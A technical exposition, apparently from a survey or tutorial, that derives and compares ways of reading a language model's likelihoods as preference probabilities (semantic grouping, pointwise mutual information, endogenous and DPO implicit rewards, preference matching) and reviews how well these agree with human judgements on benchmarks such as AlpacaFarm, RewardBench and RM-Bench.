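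Listing the options in the prompt and including a few solved examples reduced competition between different wordings of an answer. With two examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers from models trained to follow instructions. For some other models, however, listing the options lowered accuracy even though it moved probability onto the listed answers, so competition between wordings was not the only cause of their errors.

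### Deciding what counts as the same answer

Summing over meanings requires a way to decide which outputs mean the same thing, and Wiegreffe and colleagues note that we rarely know every wording of an answer. Suppose that 0.06 of the 0.15 for tea belongs to green tea and the rest to other teas:

| What counts as the same answer | Coffee | Tea | Preference probability for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
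| Only the exact words | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| The same drink, green tea only | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| The same drink, any tea | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

All three rows use the same model, and the likelihoods don't tell us which grouping is right.

Some groupings are uncontroversial. In a worked example from *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), five versions of a model spread their probability over differently capitalised forms of an answer such as "special food". Grouping five phrasings with the same meaning gave that meaning a total probability of 0.78 to 0.87 in every version. Other groupings depend on what the researcher wants to measure. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a language model groups the answers and is told to ignore length, filler words and expressions of confidence, so "Jupiter" and "I think it's Jupiter" count as one answer.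 This suits fact-checking, but someone choosing between two advisers might care a lot about how confident each one sounds.

The method also assumes that people's preferences depend only on an answer's meaning. In an experiment by Xu, Dong and colleagues, GPT-4 simulated human annotators comparing two answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" Both answers said no, but one was brief and the other added background. The simulated annotators chose the more informative answer about 70% of the time. If we grouped the two answers by their verdict, they would be a single option, and the formula could not give a probability of choosing one over the other.

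Even a perfect grouping leaves out most of the model's answers. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tracks the probability that falls outside the chosen meanings, which is 0.80 for the two drinks. If we assume only that the model behaves as if it ranked drinks at random, the preference probability for coffee can be anything from 0.05 to 0.85. To get 0.25, we have to assume that the choice axiom holds between drinks.

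### Dividing by how likely the phrase is anyway

Pointwise mutual information avoids sorting answers by meaning. It compares an answer's likelihood after the question with its likelihood without the question:

PMI(x, y) = log (p(y given x) / p(y)).

Each answer can be scored by the log of the ratio between its likelihood after the prompt and its likelihood after only "Answer:". Applying the logistic function to the difference between two answers' scores gives a preference probability. Suppose that after "Answer:", the model writes "Coffee" with probability 0.02 and "A pot of green tea" with probability 0.001. The prompt "Suggest a drink" makes coffee twice as likely and tea ten times as likely, so the preference probability for coffee is 2/12, or 0.17. The formula resembles one that divides by a reference model's likelihood, but here both likelihoods come from the same model.

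Holtzman and colleagues found that a model's estimates of p(y) varied wildly without context, so they measured p(y) after a short neutral phrase, such as "because" for questions about causes. With the largest GPT-3 model, the resulting score raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% for raw likelihoods to 58.0%. Across all their datasets, it was best or tied for best 62.5% of the time. On HellaSwag, where models choose the ending of a passage, it reached only 53.5%, compared with 77.2% for length normalisation. On the easier of two sets of school science questions, raw likelihoods were most accurate.

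These figures measure how often the top-scoring option is correct, not how often anyone would choose it. By Bayes' rule, p(y given x)/p(y) equals p(x given y)/p(x), so the score ranks answers by how likely each one makes the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that this makes questions compete with each other. If coffee is also a good answer to questions about staying awake, breakfast and Brazilian exports, its likelihood without any question is high, which lowers its score even for someone who has always preferred coffee.

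They also see no general reason why the score should pick the same answer as adding up the probabilities of each answer's different wordings. In their tests, using the score raised accuracy when the prompt didn't list the options, but generally lowered it for models that benefited from seeing the list when the prompt included one.

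## Definitions that treat the model as the optimum of a reward

Pointwise mutual information compares an answer's likelihood with a baseline, but the formula gives no reason to expect this comparison to predict anyone's choices. Another approach assumes that the model's likelihoods are the best possible for earning some reward. We can then infer the reward from the likelihoods and use it to calculate a preference probability. That probability depends on what we assume the model optimises besides the reward.

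### Reward plus entropy

A model that maximised only its reward would always write the highest-scoring output, even if only 51% of people preferred that output to the alternative (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*). We can add a bonus for variety, usually entropy, to explain why a model writes many different outputs. Entropy is the average of −log p(y) over the model's outputs. It is zero for a model that always writes the same thing and grows as the probability spreads over more outputs.

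Write R(y) for the total reward of output y, α for the weight on entropy, and π for any set of likelihoods the model could have. The model maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) × (R(y) − α log π(y)),

where the sum runs over all outputs. To find the maximum, define

p(y) = exp(R(y)/α) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(R(y)/α).

Z is the normalising constant, which makes the likelihoods sum to one. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = α log p(y) + α log Z. Substituting this into the first equation gives

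J(π) = α log Z − α × Σ π(y) log(π(y)/p(y)).

The last sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL divergence) between π and p. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so J is largest when π equals p.

As a check, suppose coffee and tea are the only outputs, their rewards are 1.39 and 0, and α is 1. Always writing "Coffee" gives a reward of 1.39 and an entropy of 0. An even split gives 0.69 of each, again totaling 1.39. A four-to-one split in favor of coffee gives a reward of 1.11 and an entropy of 0.50, for a total of 1.61, the highest possible.

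The likelihood ratio p(a)/p(b) is now exp((R(a) − R(b))/α), so the normalised likelihood ratio becomes

P(a over b) = σ((R(a) − R(b))/α).

This is a Bradley-Terry preference on total reward, with reward measured in units of α. In the drinks example, coffee's reward is 1.39 units higher than tea's, which again gives a probability of 0.80 that coffee is preferred.

We can't test this account using the likelihoods alone, because any set of positive likelihoods maximises J when R(y) = α log p(y). Calling the log-likelihood a reward therefore adds nothing unless we also claim something else about the reward, for example that it reflects what people want or predicts what the model picks in a forced choice.

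### Rewards for single tokens

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, usually divides writing into steps. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The value of an action, Q, is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The value of a state, V, is a smoothed maximum over the available actions:

V(state) = α log Σ exp(Q(state, token)/α).

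To maximise reward plus entropy, a model should choose each token with probability exp((Q − V)/α). This is the softmax function, which language models already use to turn logits into token probabilities. We can therefore read the logits as action values and recover each token's reward by subtracting the value of the next state:

reward of a token = α log(its probability) + V(before it) − V(after it).

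Suppose that "Coffee" has a probability of 0.05 as the first token, and that the end token then has a probability of 0.8. With α = 1, and V₀ and V₁ for the values before and after the word, the rewards are

"Coffee": log 0.05 + V₀ − V₁

End token: log 0.8 + V₁

Total: log 0.04 + V₀ = −3.22 + V₀.

V₁ cancels, as do all the intermediate values in a longer answer. V₀ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare coffee with tea. The token-level version therefore gives the same preference probability as before.

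In 2025, several groups used this reasoning to argue that language models already contain a reward function. They drew on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) had already rewritten one such method, inverse soft Q-learning, as ordinary next-token training with an extra term. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) went further and argued that any language model trained by next-token prediction contains a latent reward model, whose scores the paper calls the endogenous reward.

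In their proof, inverse soft Q-learning chooses action values to maximise the sum of Q − V over the tokens the expert wrote. Q − V is α times the log of a token's probability, so maximising the sum is the same as maximising the likelihood of the expert's text, which is what next-token training does. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on example answers.

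Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, derive the total reward in the same way and put it into the Plackett-Luce model, which for two answers gives the normalised likelihood ratio. They then divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, although the derivation doesn't require this. To correct for the higher likelihood of common phrases, they also combine the reward with the probability that the model picks each answer from a multiple-choice list.

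### The premise that the training text is near-optimal

These results describe what next-token training computes, but the reward reflects something worth pursuing only if the people who wrote the training text were close to optimal at pursuing it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this as a premise, along with the assumption that each action has a fixed result. The assumption about actions is harmless, since adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The premise about writers is much harder to accept for text collected from the internet.

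*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. We want a language model to learn that people hold the misconception, but not to repeat it in half of its answers. If the training text contained the false answer as often as the true one, each in a single wording, the two would have the same endogenous reward.

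Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that responses that are frequent in the training data get a higher reward, and that training on this reward could amplify a model's biases. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, call this problem mimetic bias, because the reward measures how likely a step is, not whether it follows logically. Their method samples several solutions to a problem and keeps those that pass a check, which supplies information the likelihoods lack. It then trains the model towards what the remaining solutions have in common.

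Even if the writers were optimal, the model would have to imitate them very closely. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the preference probability is at most α × H × ε / 2, where H is the number of tokens in each answer and ε is the largest gap between the writer's and the model's log-probability for any token. With α = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.03 for answers of six tokens. For answers of 200 tokens it is 1, the largest error a probability can have.

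We can also examine what the endogenous reward measures by training the model on it. If we kept the entropy bonus at weight α, the model would already be optimal and would not change. Without the bonus, training moves the model towards its most likely output. This can help in mathematics, perhaps because a model's most likely solution is often better than a typical one. Li, Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8.

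Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, found that training on log-likelihood pushed models towards predictable, less varied writing, which they call triviality bias. They corrected it by adding a bonus for tokens that are more probable under a model fine-tuned on good writing than under the general model it came from. The bonus shrinks to zero as a token's probability approaches 1. A language model graded the results. For one writing model, the plain endogenous reward lowered the literature and arts score from 70.6 to 69.6, while the corrected reward raised it to 74.2. In most other categories the plain reward raised scores too, though usually by less than the corrected reward.

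Li, Vu and colleagues also compare two models. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a model trained to maximise their sum would learn to stop early. To avoid this, the researchers subtract the log-probabilities of a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning from those of the fine-tuned model. In one example, they took a correct solution to a problem about a worker who earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for overtime, and changed the "1.2" to "2.2". The reward was low at the wrong digit and changed little for most other tokens.

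### What the likelihoods leave open

Different rewards would explain the same likelihoods, because we can infer from the likelihoods only that coffee's reward exceeds tea's by 1.39α, not what α is. If a chooser applied the logistic function to the raw difference in reward, the preference probability would follow the power formula with β equal to α. To get 0.80, we have to assume either that α is 1 or that the chooser's noise grows in proportion to α.

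The rewards of single tokens are even less certain. Adding 5 to every logit that follows "Coffee" would leave all the probabilities unchanged, but lower the reward of that word by 5 and raise that of the end token by 5. Moving reward between steps like this is called reward shaping. It doesn't affect comparisons between complete answers to one prompt, but it makes the rewards of unfinished answers partly arbitrary. Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody could recover the true reward even with complete knowledge of the expert's probabilities.

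The term V₀ also differs between prompts, so we can't say whether a model gets more reward from suggesting coffee than from answering a history question. The prompt can also change what the reward measures. Li, Xu and colleagues note that developers sometimes ask a model whether an answer is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as a score. In their framework, this score is an endogenous reward too. A model could therefore give "Coffee" a high reward as a reply to "Suggest a drink" and "Yes" a low reward as a reply to "Is coffee a good suggestion?"

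### Reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model

When developers train a model on human feedback, they normally reward it for outputs that people like and, instead of adding an entropy bonus, penalize it for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate and stops it from producing the same high-reward answer every time.

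Write p₀(y) for an output's likelihood under the reference model and β for the weight on the penalty, which is the KL divergence between the new model and the reference. The preference formula follows in five steps:

1. The model maximises Σ π(y) × (R(y) − β log(π(y)/p₀(y))).
2. Splitting the logarithm turns this into Σ π(y) × (R(y) + β log p₀(y) − β log π(y)). This is the earlier problem of reward plus entropy, with β in place of α and an extra β log p₀(y) in the reward.
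3. The earlier solution therefore applies, and the best likelihoods are p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β).
4. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives R(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z.
5. If people choose by a Bradley-Terry model on reward, then P(a over b) = σ(R(a) − R(b)). The term β log Z is the same for both outputs, so subtracting one reward from the other removes it.

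The result is

P(a over b) = σ(β log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − β log(p(b)/p₀(b))).

The cancellation matters because Z is a sum over every possible output and can't be computed for a language model. The quantity β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) is the output's implicit reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits this formula to people's choices, so it needs no separate reward model.

"Coffee" has half the likelihood it had under the reference model, and "A pot of green tea" has twice the likelihood. The odds of coffee over tea are therefore (0.5/2)^β, or 0.25^β:

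| β | Odds of coffee over tea | Preference probability for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

So tea is preferred at every β, although the model still writes "Coffee" four times as often. The formula depends on how much training changed each likelihood, and training moved probability from coffee to tea. When β is small, the penalty is light and even a small difference in reward can change the likelihoods a lot, so a given change is weaker evidence of a preference. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising posts.

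Before tuning, the two models are identical and the formula gives 0.50 for every pair. By this definition the reference model has no preferences, whereas the normalised likelihood ratio gives a 0.94 probability that it prefers coffee. The formulas agree at β = 1 only if the reference model gives both outputs the same likelihood.

Each step of DPO training raises the likelihood of the answer the annotator chose and lowers the likelihood of the one they rejected. The size of the step is proportional to the preference probability that the formula gives the rejected answer. At β = 1, the formula gives tea 0.80 and coffee 0.20, so the step is four times as large when the annotator chose coffee as when they chose tea. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

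### Telling two models apart

At β = 1, the formula also answers a question about where the outputs came from. Suppose that one of two outputs came from the tuned model and the other from the reference model, and that we don't know which is which. If both arrangements are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a came from the tuned model:

p(a) × p₀(b) / (p(a) × p₀(b) + p(b) × p₀(a)).

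For the drinks, this is 0.04 × 0.005 / (0.04 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.08) = 0.0002/0.0010 = 0.20. Dividing the top and bottom by p₀(a) × p₀(b) gives the DPO formula with β = 1. The plain ratio can be read similarly, but only if both outputs are equally common elsewhere. This formula instead uses the reference model to estimate how common each output is.

This reading requires no assumption about rewards or about how well training worked, but it holds only for β = 1. Someone who used β = 0.1 would treat the evidence as only a tenth as strong as it is. As with the plain ratio, the resulting belief about origin becomes a preference only if what distinguishes the tuned model is also what someone wants. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds on a related idea. It trains a reward model to measure the difference between two models, and uses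 it to move one model towards another that behaves as desired.

### What we need to know to use the formula

We can calculate the DPO formula for any two models that share a set of possible outputs, even if neither came from the other. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward corresponds to exactly one tuned model, once we ignore differences that depend only on the prompt. The formula therefore always returns some reward, and calling it the one that shaped the model requires three pieces of information:

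1. **The reference model.** If the reference had given each drink a likelihood of 0.02, the preference probability for coffee at β = 1 would be 0.80 instead of 0.20. Developers often train in several stages, and each earlier version is a possible reference. When the original is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute by training a model on the preferred answers.
2. **The weight on the penalty.** The best likelihoods depend only on R(y)/β, so doubling both the rewards and β would produce an identical model. To learn β, we have to ask the developers or compare the formula with actual choices.
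3. **Whether training reached the optimum.** Step 3 gives the likelihoods of a perfectly trained model, but developers often stop early and have comparisons for few of the possible outputs.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit rewards with those of an ordinary reward model on outputs outside the training data. An ordinary reward model calculates a score from the network's internal representation of a text. Implicit rewards depended more heavily on the exact tokens. Training that raises the implicit reward of one answer may therefore not raise the reward of a similar answer in other words, and may even lower it. For example, if annotators liked "A pot of green tea", training could still lower the implicit reward of "Some green tea".

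Even at the optimum, a high preference probability doesn't mean the model will write the output. If the reference model gives all correct answers to a problem a total likelihood of 10⁻²⁰, training can make each of them nine times as likely and leave the incorrect ones almost unchanged. At β = 1, the formula then gives a 90% probability that a correct answer is preferred to an incorrect one, although the model will almost never write a correct answer.

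Razin and colleagues produced this situation with Pythia-1B, a small language model. Each prompt described a network of points, and the model learned from pairs of routes, exactly one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle, a loop that visits every point exactly once. These loops are easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, the valid route had the higher implicit reward in 99.3% of pairs, but the model never succeeded when asked to write a valid route.

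### When annotators follow a different rule

DPO's formula describes annotators whose choices depend on reward. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that the formula could also describe annotators who judge only how much an answer improves on what the reference model would normally write. If so, Theorem 2 applies, and a perfect fit recovers the annotators' shared implicit preference distribution, p*.

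But suppose annotators follow the plain ratio while the developers train with DPO. A perfect fit then requires, for every pair,

β log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − β log(p(b)/p₀(b)) = log p*(a) − log p*(b).

Therefore β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) equals log p*(y) plus a constant. Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × p*(y)^(1/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The fitted model is the reference model multiplied by a power of the annotators' distribution.

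If annotators choose coffee over tea at odds of four to one, and the reference model in the table gives coffee 16 times the likelihood of tea, then a model trained with β = 1 would write "Coffee" 64 times as often as "A pot of green tea". With β = 0.1, the odds would be 16 × 4¹⁰, or about 17 million to one. In both cases, the DPO formula applied to the trained model would return the annotators' 0.80, provided we used the same β as in training. The plain ratio would return 0.98 for β = 1 and almost 1 for β = 0.1.

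Dumoulin and colleagues checked the product formula in a simulation. They started from a broad bell curve and used DPO to fit it to the choices of an annotator whose distribution had two peaks. The trained distribution matched the formula with β set to 1, 4 and 16.

Developers may want the product because it combines the reference model's fluency with the annotators' tastes. Dumoulin and colleagues also show that developers can control the balance by changing how the reference model enters the score. The fitted model can be made proportional to p₀(y)^(1−w) × p*(y)^w, for any weight w between 0 and 1. With equal weights, the odds of coffee over tea would be the square root of 16 × 4, which is 8.

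### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues object to the reference model's influence on what a tuned model writes. They consider standard training on human feedback, which fits a separate reward model and then maximises reward minus the KL penalty. By step 3, the tuned model's odds at the optimum with β = 1 are the reward model's odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. Suppose people prefer tea to coffee nine times in ten, but the reference model writes "Coffee" 99 times as often as "Tea". Even if the reward model is perfect, the tuned model will write "Coffee" 11 times as often as "Tea".

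If the reference model gives practically all the probability to one answer, the tuned model will too, whatever the minority prefers. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse and think it matters when people use a model to learn about opinion, as a restaurant chain might when deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat one. A smaller β causes a related distortion even with a neutral reference model. At β = 0.1, a 60% preference among annotators becomes a 98% share of the model's answers, because the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5¹⁰.

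To test whether the conditions for collapse occur in practice, they sampled pairs of responses to the same prompts from Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. The reference model's normalised likelihood ratios were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preference probabilities were spread much more evenly. They suspect that differences in response length partly explain this. If so, some of the apparent collapse comes from comparing exact wordings, and a minority view could still be common in the model's answers overall.

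Their solution, preference matching, is a training objective that makes the plain ratio agree with the reward model. Suppose each output earns its reward plus a bonus B that depends only on the output's likelihood. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another gains nothing, so

R(y) + B(p) + p × B′(p) = a constant,

where p is short for p(y) and B′ is the slope of B. The plain ratio matches the reward model if R(y) = log p + a constant. Combining the two equations gives

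B(p) + p × B′(p) = −log p + a constant.

The left side is the derivative of p × B(p). Integrating both sides and dividing by p gives

B(p) = −log p + C₁ + C₂/p.

The terms with C₁ and C₂ add the same amount to the average regardless of the likelihoods, so they don't affect the optimum. This leaves the entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL penalty with other common measures of distance from the reference model doesn't remove the bias.

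On its own, however, the entropy bonus produced unnatural text. In tests on OPT-1.3B, an older and smaller model, perplexity rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard training. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and a high value suggests poor text. Xiao and colleagues think the cause is the enormous number of meaningless token sequences, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable. Each sequence gets only a little probability, but their combined probability can exceed that of all the sensible answers.

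They therefore made a conditional version, which uses the entropy bonus for text that is likely enough under the reference model and the KL penalty for everything else. They measured the KL divergence between the tuned model's normalised likelihood ratios and the reward model's preference probabilities, averaged over pairs of responses:

| Model | Standard training | Conditional preference matching |
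|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (β = 1) | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B (β = 0.1) | 1.16 | 0.68 |

These are reductions of about 29% and 41%, but the match is still poor. The divergence would be 1.57 if the tuned model always wrote one answer and the reward model gave that answer a preference probability of only 0.21. It would be 2.23 if that probability were 0.11. The Llama model's responses also grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average, and its perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64.

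The likelihoods in the table of drinks could have come from either kind of training. If the developers used a KL penalty with β = 1, the reward they trained on implies that people choose coffee 20% of the time. If they used preference matching and reached the optimum, the reward implies 80%. Only the developers' records of how they trained the model could show which figure is right.

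## Tests against human judgements

Comparing formulas with human judgements tests how useful the formulas are, for example for picking the better of two responses. It can't show what the model itself prefers. A formula might predict people's choices between coffee and tea well and still be wrong about which drink the model prefers, or predict them badly and be right about the model.

Most tests against human judgements report ranking accuracy, the share of human-labelled pairs in which the model gives the preferred output the higher likelihood. We can calculate the same share for any other score, such as a length-normalised likelihood or an implicit reward. Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores, so changing the link function or β doesn't affect it. We therefore can't use these tests to distinguish the normalised likelihood ratio from the power formula, but we can use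 them to compare raw likelihoods with length-normalised ones and with likelihoods relative to a reference model. If most people preferred tea, raw likelihoods would rank the drinks incorrectly, while length-normalised likelihoods and likelihoods relative to the reference model would rank them correctly.

### Ranking accuracy after preference training

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested whether training on human preferences makes language models give preferred responses higher likelihoods. They measured the ranking accuracy of open models on samples from six datasets. One was the validation set of AlpacaFarm, in which four people judged each pair of responses. Without ties, the tuned models scored as follows:

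| Tuned model | Raw likelihood | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 54% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 53% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 54% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 53% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Tuning seems to have made little difference, since Llama-2-7B scored 42.1% and 53.0% without it. GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, scored 40.2% and 50.2%.

The raw accuracies are below one half, probably because people tend to prefer longer responses, which have lower likelihoods. The effect was stronger on test pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which come from Reddit. Raw accuracy there was 23% to 25%, and length normalisation raised it to between 41% and 45%, still worse than guessing.

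Chen and colleagues also calculated how accurate a model perfectly trained with DPO would be. As before, its odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β. If 80% of people prefer tea (odds of four to one) and the reference model's odds are 16 to one for coffee, the trained model's odds for coffee are 16/4^(1/β), so it ranks tea first only if β is below 0.5.

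Median ideal accuracies on the AlpacaFarm votes, using values of β from 0.01 to 10, were 93% to 99% for raw likelihoods and 73% to 98% with length normalisation. The tuned models' accuracies were 19 to 59 percentage points below these medians.

The ideal figures may be too high. With β = 10, even a unanimous vote, which counts as odds of about a thousand to one in the calculation, only doubles the reference model's odds. Every model without preference training ranked only 40% to 42% of the pairs correctly, yet the lowest ideal raw accuracy for three of the four models was at least 90%. For both to be true, the two responses in about half of all pairs would need reference likelihoods within a factor of two of each other, which is unlikely for whole responses. The measured accuracies don't depend on this calculation.

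The explanation that Chen and colleagues give for the low accuracies is that DPO rewards a change in the likelihoods, whatever order they started in. Let c be the log of how many times likelier the rejected response is under the reference model, and m the log of how many times likelier the preferred response is under the current model. DPO's preference probability for the preferred response is then

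σ(β × (m + c)).

The model ranks the pair correctly when m is at least zero, which requires this probability to be at least σ(βc). For the drinks, if people prefer tea, c is log 16. With β = 1, the preference probability for tea was 0.50 before training and has so far risen to 0.80, but it must reach 16/17, or 0.94, for tea to become as likely as coffee.

Long responses can need a far higher preference probability. If c is 100 and β is 0.1, it has to reach 0.99995. Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO on a dataset of conversations between people and AI assistants. In the run they describe in detail, which used Pythia-2.8B, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when the model began to overfit.

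Early in training, Pythia-2.8B's ranking accuracy rose together with the share of its answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to the reference model's. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while that share fell, so ranking more pairs correctly does not necessarily produce a better model.

### Why a later study found more agreement

In May 2026, Li reported much higher agreement for the Qwen2.5 models, using 5,120 pairs from a benchmark called RewardBench and length-normalised likelihoods:

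| Parameters | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 67.2% |
| 3 billion | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| 7 billion | 72.6% | 77.1% |

Each figure is uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points, so the gains from instruction tuning are clear only for the two larger sizes.

These likelihoods are length-normalised, so the comparable AlpacaFarm figures are the 53% to 54%, not the 40% to 42%. Part of the remaining difference may come from the models, but the choice of pairs can matter far more. With length normalisation, three of the four tuned models that Chen and colleagues tested scored 53% to 54% on AlpacaFarm but 94% to 95% on a dataset of synthetic responses.

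RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024), consists mostly of pairs with a clear reason to prefer one response. Some compare a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's, and others compare a refusal with a response that gives harmful instructions, or a correct program with one that has a bug. People checked the pairs, but most labels don't record which response people liked better. By contrast, Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement between annotators limits the achievable accuracy on older human preference datasets to between 60% and 70%.

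Two features of the pairs also suit likelihoods. By design, the preferred responses are similar in length to the rejected ones or shorter, which removes the penalty they usually incur for being longer. The main sections also include 984 pairs of programs, about a third of the total, in which one program has a bug and the two often differ by only one or two tokens. The bug is then nearly the only thing that can make their likelihoods differ, much as in the sentence pairs linguists use to test grammar.

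Li found high agreement on code and lower agreement on refusals, safety and adversarial pairs (where the worse answer looks good but may answer a slightly different question). An overall figure such as 77% therefore depends on the mix of pairs. That mix is somewhat uncertain, because RewardBench's four main sections contain only 2,985 pairs and Li doesn't explain where the additional pairs came from.

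### With and without the reference model

DPO's formula compares each likelihood with the reference model's, so it can rank a pair correctly when the likelihoods alone do not. Lambert and colleagues scored 14 tuned models both ways. With the reference model, average accuracy on the four main sections was between 69.7% and 82.2%. Without it, every model did worse, and the averages ranged from 59.6% to 66.8%. The effect varied by section:

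| Section | Change in accuracy without the reference model, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chat | −16.2 to +35.8 |
| Harder chat | −30.7 to −9.7 |
| Safety | −48.7 to −9.8 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | −1.6 to +13.7 |

Only three models, all Qwen1.5, improved in the chat section, by 25 to 36 points. Their developers did not document which reference model they used, so the researchers may have compared them with the wrong one. In another test, using a similar but wrong reference model lowered accuracy almost to chance.

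Using the reference model helped on these sections, but implicit rewards were hardly better than guessing when Lambert and colleagues tested models on four older datasets, made up largely of human judgements. Three Tülu 2 models trained with DPO scored between 47.7% and 52.8%, even with the reference model. Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model that had not trained on these datasets, scored 71.4%. GPT-4 Turbo, which judged the responses by reading them instead of by their likelihoods, scored 73.6%. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula.

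Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, made a more controlled comparison. For each of four preference datasets, they compared a DPO model with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Their test pairs mostly contrast a correct answer with an incorrect one, and the difference can be tiny. In one example, the wrong answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement when it should say superposition. The average accuracies were:

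| Training data | DPO without reference | Separate reward model | DPO with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4% | 60.1% | 62.1% |
| StackExchange | 53.6% | 56.9% | 59.9% |
| Nectar | 44.6% | 54.1% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 57.5% |

The reference model added 6 to 14 points, enough to put DPO ahead of the separate reward model each time. But it didn't remove the influence of style. Liu and colleagues wrote each answer in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. One DPO model, Tülu-2-DPO-13B, chose correctly 86.9% of the time when the correct answer had the more elaborate style, but only 37.7% when the wrong answer did.

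The reference model made little difference when Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, scored mathematical solutions one step at a time. They trained a model with DPO on correct and incorrect solutions, and took each step's reward from the likelihood of its tokens, with or without the reference model. For each problem, another model wrote 64 solutions, and the researchers chose the one whose lowest-scoring step had the highest reward. The figures below are the shares of problems for which the chosen solution was correct:

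| Model that wrote the solutions | Single solution | Best of 64, with reference | Best of 64, without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.6% | 28.8% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.6% | 57.0% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 63.2% | 72.2% | 73.2% |

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the reference model is unnecessary when the scoring model starts from a strong model already trained on preferences. Their reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was useful even without their training. Choosing among the 64 solutions by its likelihoods alone gave a correct solution 18.4%, 52.2% and 71.0% of the time.

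This result fits the reasoning section of RewardBench, where leaving out the reference model also did little harm. If the reference model already gives correct steps higher likelihoods, dividing by its likelihoods discards useful information. RM-Bench also includes mathematics and code, but its answers often differ in length and formatting, which may be why the reference model helped there. A correct solution isn't necessarily the one people would prefer, so the result is weak evidence about human judgements.

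### How implicit rewards handle new wordings

Razin and colleagues tested how heavily implicit rewards depend on exact wording. They trained models to prefer four handwritten responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. They trained each model once with DPO's implicit reward and once with a separate reward head, a small layer added to the network to compute a score. Both versions ranked all the original responses correctly. On paraphrases, the reward heads were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. That is much worse than guessing, so training had made the implicit rewards rank the paraphrases the wrong way round.

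The probabilities of the possible next tokens must sum to one, so when training raises the probability of a token in a preferred response, other tokens must lose probability. A synonym that would fit in the same place is often among the most likely alternatives, so it can lose the most. A reward head's scores don't have this constraint. If its network represents two answers similarly, raising one answer's score also raises the other's.

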